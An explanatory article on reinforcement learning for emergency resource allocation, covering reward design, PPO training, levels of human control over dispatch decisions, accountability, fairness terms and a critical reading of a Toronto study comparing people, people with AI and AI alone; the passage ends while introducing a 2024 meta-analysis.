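# Autonomous and human-supervised reinforcement learning in emergency resource allocation, and who is accountable for its decisions

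## Emergency allocation, reinforcement learning and degrees of human control

Emergency resource allocation means deciding which patient gets which ambulance, hospital bed or operating theatre when there are not enough for everyone. Dispatchers and incident commanders do this today, mostly using simple rules and their own judgement. Researchers have begun to train software for parts of the job by reinforcement learning, in which a program makes decisions in a simulated emergency, receives a score for the results, and over many repetitions comes to favour the decisions that score well. Whether such software should act without a person's approval is an open question, and most of the direct evidence comes from simulations and games.

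Suppose a commander at a train crash has 20 casualties and six ambulances (the numbers are invented). A general hospital eight minutes away has one free operating theatre. The regional trauma centre, 25 minutes away, has three free theatres and the only burns unit. Two smaller hospitals can take people with lighter injuries. This is a mass-casualty incident, an event with more casualties than local emergency care can handle in the usual way. There are about 1.1 trillion ways to assign 20 patients to four hospitals, ignoring the order of departure and including plans that overfill a hospital.

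When a patient is getting worse, delay does harm, including the time a commander spends deciding. *Optimization-Augmented Machine Learning for Vehicle Operations in Emergency Medical Services* (Rautenstrauß and Schiffer, 2025) cites a 2003 Canadian study of cardiac arrest in which each further minute before defibrillation cut the chance of survival by 23%. If that reduction compounds, a patient who waits five extra minutes has about 27% of his original chance of survival. Cardiac arrest is an extreme case, and the figure does not apply to burns or crush injuries.

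Each assignment also changes what remains for the next patient. If the commander sends a man with a broken pelvis to the general hospital, he takes up its only operating theatre. If she sends him to the trauma centre, the theatre stays free, but the ambulance is away for at least 50 minutes instead of 16. Rautenstrauß and Schiffer include the same dependence in their model of a city ambulance service, where a crew can set off for a new call only after the call has come in and the crew has finished its previous job. If a call comes in at 10:05 and is assigned to a crew that is busy until 10:20 and then has a twelve-minute drive, the patient waits 27 minutes, 15 of them because of a decision about an earlier patient.

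### The decisions inside "allocation"

Emergency allocation involves several decisions, and software can take over one of them without the others. They include ranking patients by priority (triage), dispatching a particular vehicle to each call, choosing the hospital, and deciding where idle ambulances wait between calls. For this last decision, Rautenstrauß and Schiffer distinguish redeployment, which sends a crew that has just finished a job to a waiting position, from relocation, which moves an idle crew from one waiting position to another.

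At the train crash, ranking patients and choosing their destinations are hard to separate, since it makes little sense to send the burns patient first if the burns unit has no bed for her. Waiting positions hardly matter, because no ambulance is idle. They matter more on an ordinary day in a city, and the ambulance studies mostly concern dispatch and waiting positions. Disaster planning is broader still, and *Recent Advances in Disaster Emergency Response Planning* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2025) counts casualty transport as one of five areas, alongside evacuation, facility siting, search and rescue, and relief distribution. A good result on one of these problems is weak evidence that a method will work on another.

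The decisions also differ in how much room they leave for optimization. Emergency agencies told Pettet, Baxter and colleagues (*Designing Decision Support Systems for Emergency Response*, 2022) that dispatch is legally constrained. Judging from a phone call how badly someone is hurt is very hard, so the agencies send the nearest available unit in case the injury is severe. Pettet and colleagues therefore did not change dispatch and worked on where ambulances should wait. At a crash site, where medics have already examined the casualties, this reason for a fixed rule is weaker.

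### How a program learns to allocate

Reinforcement learning describes a repeated decision in terms of states, actions, rewards and a policy. The state is the information the program has when it chooses. At the crash, it would include each waiting patient's injuries and urgency, the free beds and theatres at each hospital, and the positions of the ambulances. An action is one of the choices available in that state, such as sending patient 7 to the trauma centre in ambulance 3. The reward is a number that follows the action, high if things went well and negative if, for example, a patient died. The reward function is the formula that produces this number. The policy is the rule that selects an action based on the current state. Training changes the policy but not the reward function, which the designers wrote.

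*Reinforcement learning for healthcare operations management* (Wu, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a model by Dai and Shi of patients waiting in the emergency department for a ward bed. The model's state includes the number of patients in each queue and the possible discharges. When the right ward is full, the hospital can keep a patient waiting or use a less suitable ward, and the model weighs the drawbacks of each option.

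The program aims at the expected total of the rewards over a whole run:

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

R₁ is the reward after the first action, R₂ the reward after the second, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A death in the second hour counts as much as one in the first minute if γ is 1. If γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts, so the program may give the last operating theatre to a patient who could have gone elsewhere. The mathematics also assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and action. If it matters how long a patient has been lying beside the track, the designers have to include his waiting time in the state.

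The program learns by trial and error. In each run, called an episode, a simulator generates an incident and the program assigns patients until none is left. Along the way, it corrects its estimates of how good each situation is. The simplest correction that Wu and colleagues describe is one-step temporal difference learning. Suppose, as an invented example, that the program rates "one theatre free, two ambulances on scene" at 50 points. It takes an action, collects 10 points, and arrives in a state that it rates at 20. Without discounting, this gives a value of 30, so 50 looks too high. One run could be a fluke, so the program moves the estimate only part of the way, say a tenth, to 48. Over many episodes these corrections add up, and the policy comes to favour the actions with the best estimated totals. The program learns from the scores alone and is never told which hospital was the right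 one.

The simulator is necessary because mass-casualty incidents are too rare to supply enough examples, and no one would let a program be trained on real casualties. Liu, Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Using AI to Optimize Patient Transfer and Resource Utilization During Mass-Casualty Incidents*, used 10,000 simulated incidents. If the simulator has no closed bridges and no hospitals that overstate their free beds, the policy will not have been trained on either.

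### Rules, forecasts and policies

According to Rautenstrauß and Schiffer, dispatchers mainly work by rules such as sending the closest available ambulance and returning it afterwards to a fixed station. Fixed rules like these are fast and need no training, and anyone can explain them later, but they do not account for the next call.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that ambulance X is four minutes from a patient and ambulance Y is six, but X is the only cover for the north of the city. With X gone, a northern caller would wait 15 minutes instead of four. If the chance of a northern call in that time is 30%, sending X saves this patient two minutes but adds an expected 3.3 minutes of delay in the north. The closest-unit rule sends X. A policy that minimizes average response time would send Y, as long as nobody else is likely to need Y. That choice is harder to explain to the patient's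 family, because he waits two minutes longer for the sake of someone who may never call.

In a numerical test on San Francisco's 911 call data, Rautenstrauß and Schiffer's policies, which anticipate future calls, cut mean response time by up to 30% compared with current practice. Their software learned by imitating decisions that an optimiser had computed with all the calls known in advance, rather than by trial and error, as in reinforcement learning. The result therefore supports anticipation in general more than reinforcement learning.

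Pettet and colleagues are rather sceptical of learned policies for ambulances. They point out that 20 ambulances and 30 waiting places allow about 7.3 × 10²⁵ assignments, that training on problems of this size converges slowly, and that a city may have changed by the time the policy is ready. They prefer online planning, in which a program searches for a good action when a decision is needed, using a model of the city that operators can update when an ambulance breaks down or calls start to come from a different district. The drawback is that the search has to finish while somebody waits, whereas most of the computing for a trained policy happens beforehand.

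A forecasting model might estimate the probability of a crash on each stretch of motorway, but someone still has to decide where to station the ambulances. The forecast that scores best does not always lead to the best decision. Pettet and colleagues tested this with three years of accident data from Tennessee's interstate highways. They fed several models' forecasts into the same allocation program and measured response times to simulated incidents. The models that did best on standard measures such as the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of accidents predicted, reduced response times less than models with worse scores.

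This fits Rautenstrauß and Schiffer's explanation that training a model only to reduce its forecasting error ignores how the forecasts affect later decisions. Some errors send an ambulance to the wrong side of town, while others don't change any decision. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it scores decisions by their outcomes, but the results then depend heavily on the reward function, which somebody has to write.

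### From the commander alone to the AI alone

Once a policy exists, somebody has to settle how much of the choosing to hand over. For the choice of hospital at the train crash, there are four main arrangements, in order of decreasing human control:

1. The person decides alone. The commander picks the hospital, and any software merely shows her the map and the bed counts.
2. The AI suggests and the person approves, an arrangement known as human-in-the-loop. The screen proposes the trauma centre for patient 7, and the ambulance stays where it is until the commander accepts or picks another hospital.
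3. The AI acts unless the person stops it, which is a human veto. The same proposal appears with, say, 20 seconds on a clock, and the crew leaves when the time runs out.
4. The AI acts alone. The crew receives its destination from the policy, and no person reviews that decision.

A commander overrides the policy when she replaces its choice with her own. Approval and veto can look much alike on a screen, but they work differently when the commander is busy with something else. Patient 7 waits for her if the policy needs her approval, but if she only has a veto, he leaves for the hospital the policy chose, even if that choice is a mistake.

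This way of ordering control goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of people remotely operating underwater vehicles and their manipulator arms. Their scale had ten levels, which ranged from the person doing the whole task to the machine doing it alone. It spread far beyond undersea work, and in 2000 Sheridan remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

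One problem with a single ladder is that a task has parts. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, each of which designers can automate to a different degree. Bed counts could update automatically while the commander still chooses the hospital. The paper also points out that automation changes what people do rather than simply taking work away from them. Approving 20 suggestions is a different job from making 20 choices, and a commander may be worse at it.

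### Cause, blame, explanation and compensation

Suppose patient 7 has severe burns. The policy proposes the general hospital because it is close, and the commander approves. The patient dies there because the hospital has no burns unit. People will ask who was responsible, and they may mean several things by that.

They may be asking about causal contribution, the part of a difference in outcome traceable to one actor's choices. If patient 7 would have lived at the trauma centre, the policy's proposal contributed to his death. The commander's approval also contributed if she could have sent him there instead.

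Moral responsibility is about who deserves blame. It ordinarily requires some knowledge and control, so a commander who had ten seconds to decide and had not seen the burns record may have contributed to the death without deserving blame for it. It is doubtful that a program can deserve blame at all. This doubt leads to the worry about a "responsibility gap", where a harm seems to call for someone to blame but nobody meets the conditions.

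Accountability is the duty to explain a decision and to bear the consequences if it was wrong. The ambulance service may owe the family an explanation of why patient 7 went to the general hospital even if none of its staff were to blame.

Liability is the legal obligation to compensate for harm or accept a penalty for it. The law can hold an organisation liable, such as the service or the software's maker, even if it made no decision about patient 7 on the day.

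Control over an allocation decision and accountability for it can fall to different parties, and this separation is likely to grow as the policy does more. In the simulated incidents of Liu and colleagues, the policy did better alone than when people worked with its suggestions, and they leave the division of accountability between software and user to further research. If the same held at a real crash, requiring the commander's approval would on average make outcomes worse for the casualties, so there would have to be another reason to keep her involved. She might catch a rare failure that the simulator never contained. Or her role might be to ensure that someone is accountable, though it seems odd to hold a person accountable for choices that she mostly improves by leaving them alone.

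## Turning an emergency into a learning problem

Like the commander at the train crash, the program that Liu and colleagues trained in Toronto must choose a hospital for each casualty. To train it, they had to specify what information the program receives, which choices it has and how many points each result earns. The points deserve the closest look from anyone who might let such a program act alone, because they determine which patients it favours when it can't help everyone.

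### What the program sees and what it can choose

The program represents each patient by an identification number, a severity code and a list of needs. The code is 3 for critical, 2 for severe, 1 for minor and 0 for dead. The list has eight yes-or-no entries: ventilator, emergency care, intensive care bed, operating theatre, red blood cells for transfusion, burns centre, paediatrics and obstetrics. Patient 7 might appear as a critical patient who needs a ventilator, an intensive care bed, blood and a burns centre. The record would not reflect that he is 70 or has a weak heart unless a medic had already allowed for that in his severity code.

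Each hospital has a location, a level from 1 (most capable) to 3, and a capacity for each of the same eight resources. The program also has the travel time from the incident to every hospital. This formal description does not include ambulances, although the program's dashboard shows how many are available.

An action assigns every patient to a hospital, and Liu and colleagues allow only assignments that stay within the hospitals' capacities. If the trauma centre has three free theatres, the program can't send it four patients who need surgery, however many points that would earn. Real hospitals can sometimes make room by postponing planned operations, but the program can use that room only if someone updates the count. Overstating capacity is more dangerous, because if the centre reports three free theatres but has only two, the program can send it a third patient who needs surgery.

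### Training on 10,000 incidents

The 10,000 simulated incidents each had between 10 and 500 casualties and varied in injuries and hospital resources. With only four hospitals and no capacity limits, there are about a million ways to assign 10 patients and about 10³⁰¹ ways to assign 500. The program can't memorize good assignments, so it uses a neural network, which has to apply what worked in one incident to similar ones.

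The training method was proximal policy optimization (PPO). The one-step correction in the previous section improves the program's estimates of how good a situation is. PPO uses such estimates to adjust a policy, which gives each available action a probability. After a batch of simulated incidents, the program compares the results that followed each action with its estimate for that situation. The difference is the action's advantage. The program then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely in similar situations and those with a negative advantage less likely.

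The risk is that one lucky batch changes the policy too much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the policy sends patients like patient 7 to the trauma centre 10% of the time, and that in one batch this turns out 50 points better than expected. If the program jumped straight to 90%, it would rarely try the other hospitals again and would learn little more about them. PPO discourages jumps like this. Chowdhury, Prapti and colleagues (2026), in *CoRe-MARL*, a study of relief supplies that uses the same method, give the quantity that the program tries to make as large as possible, averaged over many actions:

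min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

A is the advantage, and r is the action's new probability divided by its old one. The clip function replaces any r below 1 − ε or above 1 + ε with the nearer limit. Taking the smaller of the clipped and unclipped values ensures that a change for the worse always counts in full. If ε is 0.2 and A is 50, raising the probability from 10% to 12% makes r equal to 1.2 and gives a value of 1.2 × 50 = 60. Raising it to 15% would give 75 without the limit but still gives 60 with it, so going past 12% adds nothing for this batch. The program then repeats the process, using the adjusted policy on new incidents. At that pace, going from 10% to 90% takes about a dozen rounds, and the new incidents in each round can show whether the first batch was misleading.

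Liu and colleagues chose PPO partly for its stability, which they consider especially suitable where poor decisions have serious consequences. But this stability applies to training, when no real patient is at risk. The trained policy can still send someone to the wrong hospital, particularly in an incident unlike the 10,000 it trained on.

### How the points work

For a patient who survives, the reward depends on two fractions:

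PT = max(0, 1 − t / T)

PQ = q / Q

Here t is the time from when the patient enters the system to when he reaches the hospital, and T is the estimated time he could survive without treatment. PT is the share of his survival time left when he arrives. Q is the number of resource types he needs, and q is how many of them the hospital has available. Liu and colleagues call both fractions penalties, but both add to the reward, so higher values are better.

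The number of points for each fraction depends on the patient's severity and the hospital's level:

| Patient | Points for resources | Points for time, level 1 | Points for time, level 2 | Points for time, level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 300 × PQ | 300 × PT | 150 × PT | 0 |
| Severe | 200 × PQ | 200 × PT | 200 × PT | 100 × PT |
| Minor | 100 × PQ | 0 | 50 × PT | 100 × PT |

The agent receives no reward for quickly getting a patient with minor injuries to a level 1 hospital or a critical patient to a level 3 hospital. The first rule steers patients with minor injuries away from the trauma centres.

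In an invented case, a critical patient can survive for 60 minutes, and an ambulance is ready to leave. A level 1 hospital 30 minutes away has all four resources he needs, while a level 2 hospital 12 minutes away has three of them.

Level 1: 300 × 1 + 300 × (1 − 30/60) = 300 + 150 = 450

Level 2: 300 × 3/4 + 150 × (1 − 12/60) = 225 + 120 = 345

The level 1 hospital scores higher, and would continue to do so until it was 51 minutes away, when both hospitals would score 345. At 50 minutes, the patient would arrive with only ten minutes to spare. The scores don't allow for error in his estimated survival time, so the level 1 hospital would still score higher at that distance even if he could actually survive only 45 minutes and would die on the way.

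The result also depends on setting the value of time at a level 2 hospital to 150 rather than 300. If it were 300 there too, the nearer hospital would score higher, with 465 points. The missing resource lowers the score by 75 points whichever of the four it is, even though a patient may manage for an hour without an intensive care bed but not without blood.

Time is counted from when the patient enters the system, so waiting for a decision also lowers the score. After a ten-minute wait, the two scores fall to 400 and 320, and the level 1 hospital scores higher only for drives of up to 46 minutes.

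The program can't do this arithmetic exactly because the formal description of a patient includes neither his survival time nor how long he has waited. The program can only learn what tends to score well for critical patients with the same needs. The patient lying beside the track raised the same problem.

### Who decides what a death costs

The program loses 600 points if a critical patient dies before it has assigned them to a hospital, and 400 if a severe patient does. Three such deaths among severe patients therefore count the same as two among critical patients.

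This ratio is a value judgement, and it can change who lives. Suppose two patients will die unless they get the last intensive care bed. The critical patient has a 50% chance of surviving with it, and the severe patient has a 70% chance. Leaving the other terms aside, the bed prevents an expected loss of 0.5 × 600 = 300 points if it goes to the critical patient and 0.7 × 400 = 280 if it goes to the severe one, so the critical patient gets it. If every death carried the same penalty, the severe patient would get it, and on average more people would survive.

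A higher penalty for a critical patient's death makes sense only if the designer thinks that death is worse than another patient's. Critical patients usually have less time, and the designer may want the program to attend to them first, but the time term already covers urgency by deducting more points per minute of delay when a patient has a short survival time. Raising the penalty to reflect urgency would count it twice.

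A different scale applies to patients who die after the program has assigned them to a hospital. The program loses 300 points at level 1, 200 at level 2 and 100 at level 3, whatever the patient's severity. If a critical patient is certain to die, the program scores 500 points higher by assigning him to a level 3 hospital than by leaving him unassigned. One could defend this as a way to keep trauma places for people who can still benefit, but it is a harsh rule to put into a formula without discussion. Liu and colleagues justify their reward with four principles, but these do not explain the rule. They say that large penalties for deaths guide the program towards survival, but not why the penalty for the same death should be smaller at a less capable hospital.

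In Toronto, the research team evidently set these numbers. Its members came from surgery, anaesthesia and computer science. Their training gives them authority on how much a burned patient loses without a burns centre, but no special authority on how many severe patients' deaths equal one critical patient's. The team names no public body that approved the figures, and hardly needed one for a simulation. An ambulance service that used the program would need such approval, or would at least have to adopt the figures as its own.

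The ventilator protocols that US state governments drew up during the COVID-19 pandemic are a precedent. They set out who would get a ventilator if there were too few. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Efficient and Fair Allocation of Healthcare Resources* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2023) describes how much they differed. New York's protocol aimed to save the most lives in the short term and ignored age and existing illnesses. Those of Maryland and Pennsylvania also gave priority to younger patients and to people without existing conditions. New York's set out when to take a ventilator from one patient to save another, while Maryland's had no mechanism for doing so. The protocols expressed the same kind of judgement as the Toronto weights, but in words, and the states had public authority to make it.

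Public authority doesn't guarantee a fair result. Li and colleagues cite an evaluation which found that most such protocols were significantly less likely to give ventilators to Black patients. Their own program gets one point for each patient who leaves hospital alive after ventilation and loses one for each death, with no difference for severity. A further term compares the racial mix of the patients who received ventilators with the mix of those who needed them, and a weight λ (lambda) sets how much a mismatch costs. In effect, λ is the number of survivors the designer would give up for a closer match. (As printed, the formula adds the mismatch to the reward, which would encourage it, but the text makes clear that it is a penalty.)

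Potential patients could also help set the weights, though this seems to be rare. *Scaling the Queue* (2026), on software that classifies complaints to New York City's services, reports no earlier work in its area that based a reward function on a process involving the affected communities. Whoever sets the weights has to do so before training, because changing them afterward doesn't alter a policy that has already learned from the old ones. A commander who thinks all deaths should count equally can override a single choice during an emergency, but she can't change the weights the policy learned from.

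### Where ambulances wait

Because dispatchers must generally send the nearest free unit, researchers have mainly used learning to decide where ambulances wait. This affects which unit will be nearest when the next call comes. The usual aim is a short average response time, so the designer doesn't have to choose how much weight to give different injuries.

Sivagnanam, Pettet and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Coordination for Emergency Responder Stationing*, divided the city into regions. One learning program decides how many ambulances each region gets, and another in each region decides which depots they wait at. When an ambulance leaves for a call, its region's program can reposition the remaining ones without considering every depot in the city. The first program recalculates each region's share when the forecast of calls changes.

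The top program is hard to train because a quick response in one region is little evidence of whether ambulances are well distributed across all regions. Sivagnanam and colleagues therefore score it on the regional programs' estimates of response times rather than on individual responses, and give more weight to regions where more calls are expected.

The best earlier method used the same division into regions but searched for a good arrangement each time by simulating many possible futures, which took two to four minutes per decision. The average response in Nashville takes about 4.8 minutes, so a neighbourhood could have an emergency before the search finished and a replacement ambulance could be sent. The trained programs take 0.22 seconds. In ten simulated eleven-day periods based on Nashville's records, they also shortened the average response by 5 seconds with five regions and by 13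 seconds with seven. With a single program for the whole city, the average response was 66 seconds longer than with the regional arrangement.

The faster decisions matter more than the 5 seconds saved in response time, which is less than 2% of the average. Two of the researchers, Mukhopadhyay and Dubey, had also worked on the paper by Pettet and colleagues that warned of slow training and outdated policies. The later programs partly address that warning because they take the current forecast of calls as an input, so they can adapt when demand moves across the city. But training took up to 14 days for the larger regions, and a city that opened new depots might have to repeat it.

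Rautenstrauß and Schiffer combine learning with optimization differently, by training software to imitate decisions computed in hindsight. They split the hindsight solution for a past day into single moments, each with the situation and the decision that turned out best. For a new situation, a neural network scores every possible pairing of an ambulance with a call or a waiting position, and a standard matching algorithm selects the feasible pairings with the highest total score. Training adjusts the network until the matching reproduces the hindsight decisions as closely as possible. Unlike the Nashville method, this one also chooses which ambulance to dispatch, so a service that must send the nearest unit could use only part of it.

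A program trained only on perfect decisions has no examples of what to do after a mistake. Rautenstrauß and Schiffer therefore replaced 80 of their 250 training examples with situations that followed from deliberately worse decisions. In their San Francisco test, this helped when there were only 25 ambulances. During the quiet night hours, the mean response time was then 13% shorter than when crews always returned to a fixed station, and 8% shorter than when they went to the closest station. In the busy afternoon, these improvements shrank to about 7% and 2.5%. With 50 ambulances, roughly the number the city actually had, the best improvements were 19% and 28%.

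So the gain was smallest when ambulances were few and calls were many. This makes sense, because only idle ambulances can be positioned in advance. The headline figure of up to 30% is therefore weak evidence of how much positioning would help in a mass-casualty incident, when every vehicle is busy.

All of these figures depend on how well the simulation matches a real service. *A Realistic Discrete Event Simulation model for Ambulance Location and Deployment* (De Santis, Iannazzo and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of such studies in which 66% set the time for assessing a call to zero or did not mention it, 78% ignored the crew's preparation time, and 47% left out the time spent at the hospital. De Santis and colleagues report that omissions like these can make repositioning look significantly more effective than it is. A crew may have to stay with a patient for hours because the emergency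 department has no free bed, and a simulated crew that skips this wait is back on the road too soon. Rautenstrauß and Schiffer leave out the time a crew needs to set off, and Sivagnanam and colleagues assume that treatment at the scene always takes 20 minutes. The Toronto reward has a similar gap because it counts time only until the patient reaches the hospital. If six ambulances arrive at the trauma centre together, the reward for the sixth patient's timely arrival is the same as for the first's, even if the sixth then waits in the corridor.

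### Putting fairness into the reward

A program that minimizes the average response time can neglect places with few calls. If 900 of a service's 1,000 calls come from the town and 100 from the countryside, saving one minute on every town call improves the average as much as saving nine minutes on every countryside call. Designers who object to this can change the measure the program optimizes.

Tonwe (2025), in *OPTIC-ER*, did so for emergency services in Rivers State, Nigeria. Her program chooses a facility, such as a clinic or a fire station, for each incident, and its reward is

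1 − α(t − t*)

where t is the travel time from the chosen facility, t* is the travel time from the fastest one that can be reached, and α (alpha) sets the penalty per minute. Let α be 0.05. In a village where the fastest help takes 40 minutes, the program earns the full point for choosing it and half a point for a facility 50 minutes away. In the city, where the fastest help takes 5 minutes, a choice that takes 15 also earns half a point. Ten avoidable minutes cost the same in both places, and the program loses nothing because a village is remote.

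The reward accounts for equity in this way, without a separate term. The villagers still wait 40 minutes, since the formula counts only the delay that a better choice would have avoided. Tonwe treats every incident separately and does not model full facilities or ambulances that are already out, so the program never has to choose between helping the village and helping the city.

Tonwe trained the program on 2,000 simulated incidents and tested it on 500 new ones. Only 197 of the test incidents were solvable, presumably because the road map connected the others to no suitable facility. The program found the fastest facility in all 197 (100%). Sending help from the geographically nearest facility was fastest in only 124 (62.94%), and it added an average of 17.37 avoidable minutes per incident. Both percentages exclude the other 303 incidents, which had the worst access.

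The test was also easier than it sounds, because the program's input includes how much slower each facility is than the best choice. A program that simply picked the facility where this number is zero would also have scored 100%. The comparison does show that travel time by road is a better guide than distance on a map, but it is weak evidence that reinforcement learning was necessary, and it hardly tests fairness. Tonwe's maps of badly served areas may be more useful for fairness than the dispatch policy. She projects that one new health facility in the district of Khana would cut the average response time there from about 19 minutes to about 5, which no choice among the existing facilities could do.

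The relief study by Chowdhury and colleagues has explicit fairness terms, and there the places really do compete. Six centres share supplies after a disaster, and all of them receive the same reward:

w₁ × (service at the worst-served centre) − w₂ × (gap between centres) − w₃ × (shortfall below a minimum)

Service is the share of demand that a centre meets. The gap is the average distance of the centres' service levels from their mean, and the minimum applies to the whole network. In another invented example, three centres have equal demand, the minimum is 50%, w₁ and w₂ are 1, and w₃ is 2. If the centres meet 90%, 80% and 10% of their demand, the reward is 0.10 − 0.33 = −0.23. If they meet 60%, 55% and 50%, the reward is 0.50 − 0.03 = 0.47, although the network serves 55% of demand instead of 60%.

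The last term is there because a program could also close the gap by serving everyone badly. If all three centres met 20% of demand, the first two terms would give 0.20, higher than the −0.23 of the very unequal plan. Subtracting twice the 30-point shortfall lowers the score to −0.40. With w₃ equal to 1, the score would be −0.10, and serving everyone badly would still score higher than the unequal plan.

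On 20 simulated disasters that it had not trained on, the learned policy raised service at the worst-served centre by about 50% compared with centres that kept all their supplies. But it met 62.8% of total demand, while the centres that kept their supplies met 66.9%. A simple rule, under which each centre sends its surplus to the others in equal parts, met 69.8%. Compared with that rule, the learned policy narrowed the gap between centres by 17%, but it improved service at the worst-served centre by only 4%, which was not statistically significant. Whether the narrower gap is worth seven percentage points of total demand depends on how much weight each goal gets, and Chowdhury and colleagues explicitly put the worst-served first.

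Fairness doesn't always worsen performance this much compared with current practice. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Joint Police Patrol and Dispatch* (2024) describes a reward that penalizes delays differently for different groups of people. In its simulations, a policy optimized without this correction produced a particularly large gap in response times between two groups. The corrected policy had a smaller gap and was still faster overall than the simple rule it was compared with.

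A service can also spread the disadvantage over time. *Fairness over time in dynamic resource allocation with an application in Healthcare* (2021) proposes placing ambulances so that the same people don't always lack quick access. A city can do this by moving the gap in its coverage from one district to another. The train crash allows only one allocation, with no later round to make up for it, so the weights must determine in advance who goes without.

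## Comparing people, people with AI, and AI alone

In a preprint posted in September 2025, Liu and colleagues used a simulation to compare people deciding alone, people who could ask their trained program for suggestions, and the program deciding alone. Of the 30 participants, six were trauma surgeons from a busy trauma hospital, with an average age of 41, and 24 were medical trainees, with an average age of 26. From the results, Liu and colleagues concluded that the program did better alone.

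### The Toronto experiment

After a training session, each participant managed two simulated incidents in the Greater Toronto Area, the first with 20 casualties and the second with 60. They managed each incident twice, once alone and once with the program's help. Some started alone and others with the program, so that practice wouldn't favour either condition. Casualties, ambulances and hospital resources became available gradually. Participants used a dashboard to drag each patient to a hospital. When the program was available, they could ask it for a suggestion and accept or decline it. This gave them more control than the approval arrangement at the train crash, where the program proposes a hospital for every patient.

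Liu and colleagues measured completion time, mortality and resource match. Completion time runs from the start of the simulation to the last decision. Mortality is the share of patients who died in the simulation. Resource match is the share of a patient's needed resources that the assigned hospital could provide, averaged over all patients.

| Measure | Casualties | Experts alone | Experts with AI | Trainees alone | Trainees with AI |
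|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion time (minutes) | 20 | 52.3 | 39.3 | 53.0 | 39.4 |
| Completion time (minutes) | 60 | 105.7 | 73.1 | 139.6 | 72.4 |
| Mortality | 20 | 0% | 0% | 1.46% | 0.21% |
| Mortality | 60 | 4.50% | 3.00% | 6.92% | 2.88% |
| Resource match | 20 | 92.0% | 98.1% | 89.7% | 98.1% |
| Resource match | 60 | 84.7% | 93.6% | 80.5% | 92.8% |

With 60 casualties, average mortality across all 30 participants fell from 6.43% to 2.87% when the program was available, or from about 116 deaths to 52 among 1,800 simulated patients. Four in five participants were trainees, so the average mostly reflects their improvement. Among the experts' 360 patients, deaths fell from about 16 to 11, which is a better guide for a service with experienced commanders.

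With 20 casualties, mortality fell from 1.17% to 0.17%. Liu and colleagues describe this as an 85.71% reduction, but that is a fall from seven deaths to one among 600 simulated patients. They also overstate how certain it is. They report a paired t-test result (the average improvement divided by its uncertainty) of 7.82, but with the spreads they give for the two conditions, it can't be higher than about 4.5. Those spreads suggest that seven participants lost one patient each, which would make the result between 2.3 and 2.7. An improvement that large would arise by chance about one to three times in a hundred, not less than once in a thousand as they report. The mortality result for 60 casualties doesn't have this problem.

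Participants also found the work much easier with the program. Their average score on a standard workload questionnaire fell from 63.7 to 31.4. A lower workload may leave a commander more attention for the rest of the incident, but it could also mean that she has stopped checking the program's suggestions.

### The program on its own

Liu and colleagues chart the AI-only results but give no values for them in their table or text. The table still limits how much better the program alone could have done. With 20 casualties, people using the program lost one patient in 600, so the program alone could have saved at most one more. It couldn't have had lower mortality than the experts there, because none of their patients died. Any sizeable advantage in lives saved must come from the 60-casualty incident, where mortality with the program's help was 2.87%.

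The statistics for the three-way comparison are also odd. For completion time, the paper reports a repeated-measures analysis, which compares people with themselves, with a result of F(2, 87) = 892.31. The 87 measures how much independent information the data contain. It should be 2 × 29 = 58 for 30 people measured under three conditions, whereas three separate groups of 30 would give 90 − 3 = 87. So the analysis apparently treated 30 runs of the program as a third group of participants. But running one program 30 times on the same incident is weak evidence of how it would perform in another. The difference in completion time is so large that a correct analysis would probably still find one. The paper's summary also reports that the program outperforms trauma surgeons (p < 0.001), but doesn't specify the measure.

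More seriously, the test favoured the program. The resource match is the fraction PQ from the program's reward, averaged over patients, and the reward also counted deaths and time. The program had trained on 10,000 incidents to improve measures like these, while the participants had one training session.

An experienced surgeon may also have goals that the measures leave out. Spreading patients out to avoid a queue at the trauma centre could only lower her score, because neither the three measures nor the reward includes waiting after arrival.

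The test incidents came from the same kind of simulator as the training incidents, and Liu and colleagues don't say whether they kept the test incidents out of training. They also mention no errors in the records. A patient listed on the dashboard as needing a burns centre does need one, and a bed shown as free is free. People therefore had few chances to notice that something on the screen was wrong, which is what a human check is supposed to do at a real crash.

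If the program was better alone, people may have declined good suggestions or failed to ask for them, or they may have chosen the same hospitals as the program but more slowly. With 60 casualties and the program's help, they took an average of 73 seconds per patient, although part of this was waiting for patients to appear. A faster interface could fix only the slowness. The paper doesn't report how often participants asked for suggestions or declined them, which would help to separate the two explanations.

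### What the experts contributed

With the program's help, the trainees did about as well as the experts. With 60 casualties, mortality was 2.88% for the trainees and 3.00% for the experts, and the experts' resource match was less than a percentage point higher. Without the program, the experts had done clearly better on both measures. So on these measures, the program made up for most or all of the trainees' lack of experience.

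The study was so small that it could easily have missed a useful contribution from the experts. It included only six of them, and the difference of 0.12 percentage points is less than half a death in 360 patients. A rough calculation from the reported spreads gives a range from about one point in the experts' favour to a little over one point in the trainees' favour, and one point is a third of all deaths when mortality is 3%.

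With 20 casualties, the spread of the participants' resource match scores shrank from 2.76 to 0.27 percentage points, and nearly everyone scored about 98%. We would expect this if almost everyone accepted almost every suggestion. In that case, comparing assisted experts with assisted trainees mostly compares the program with itself. That comparison can't show whether an expert would have recognized a bad suggestion, because there may have been hardly any.

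### The record from 2020 to 2023

Beyond the single Toronto study, researchers have compared people, AI and the two together on many other tasks. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported results for people alone, AI alone and the combination. Some participants were doctors, and others were students or paid online workers.

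These experiments measured different things, such as accuracy, errors or quality. To put them on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between two averages in units of the spread of the results:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s

M₁ is the average for the combination, M₂ is the average for whatever it is compared with, and s is the standard deviation within the groups. J is a correction for small samples that is close to 1 in large ones. If an AI alone averages 80 points on a test, people using it average 77.7, and the standard deviation is 10, then g is −0.23.

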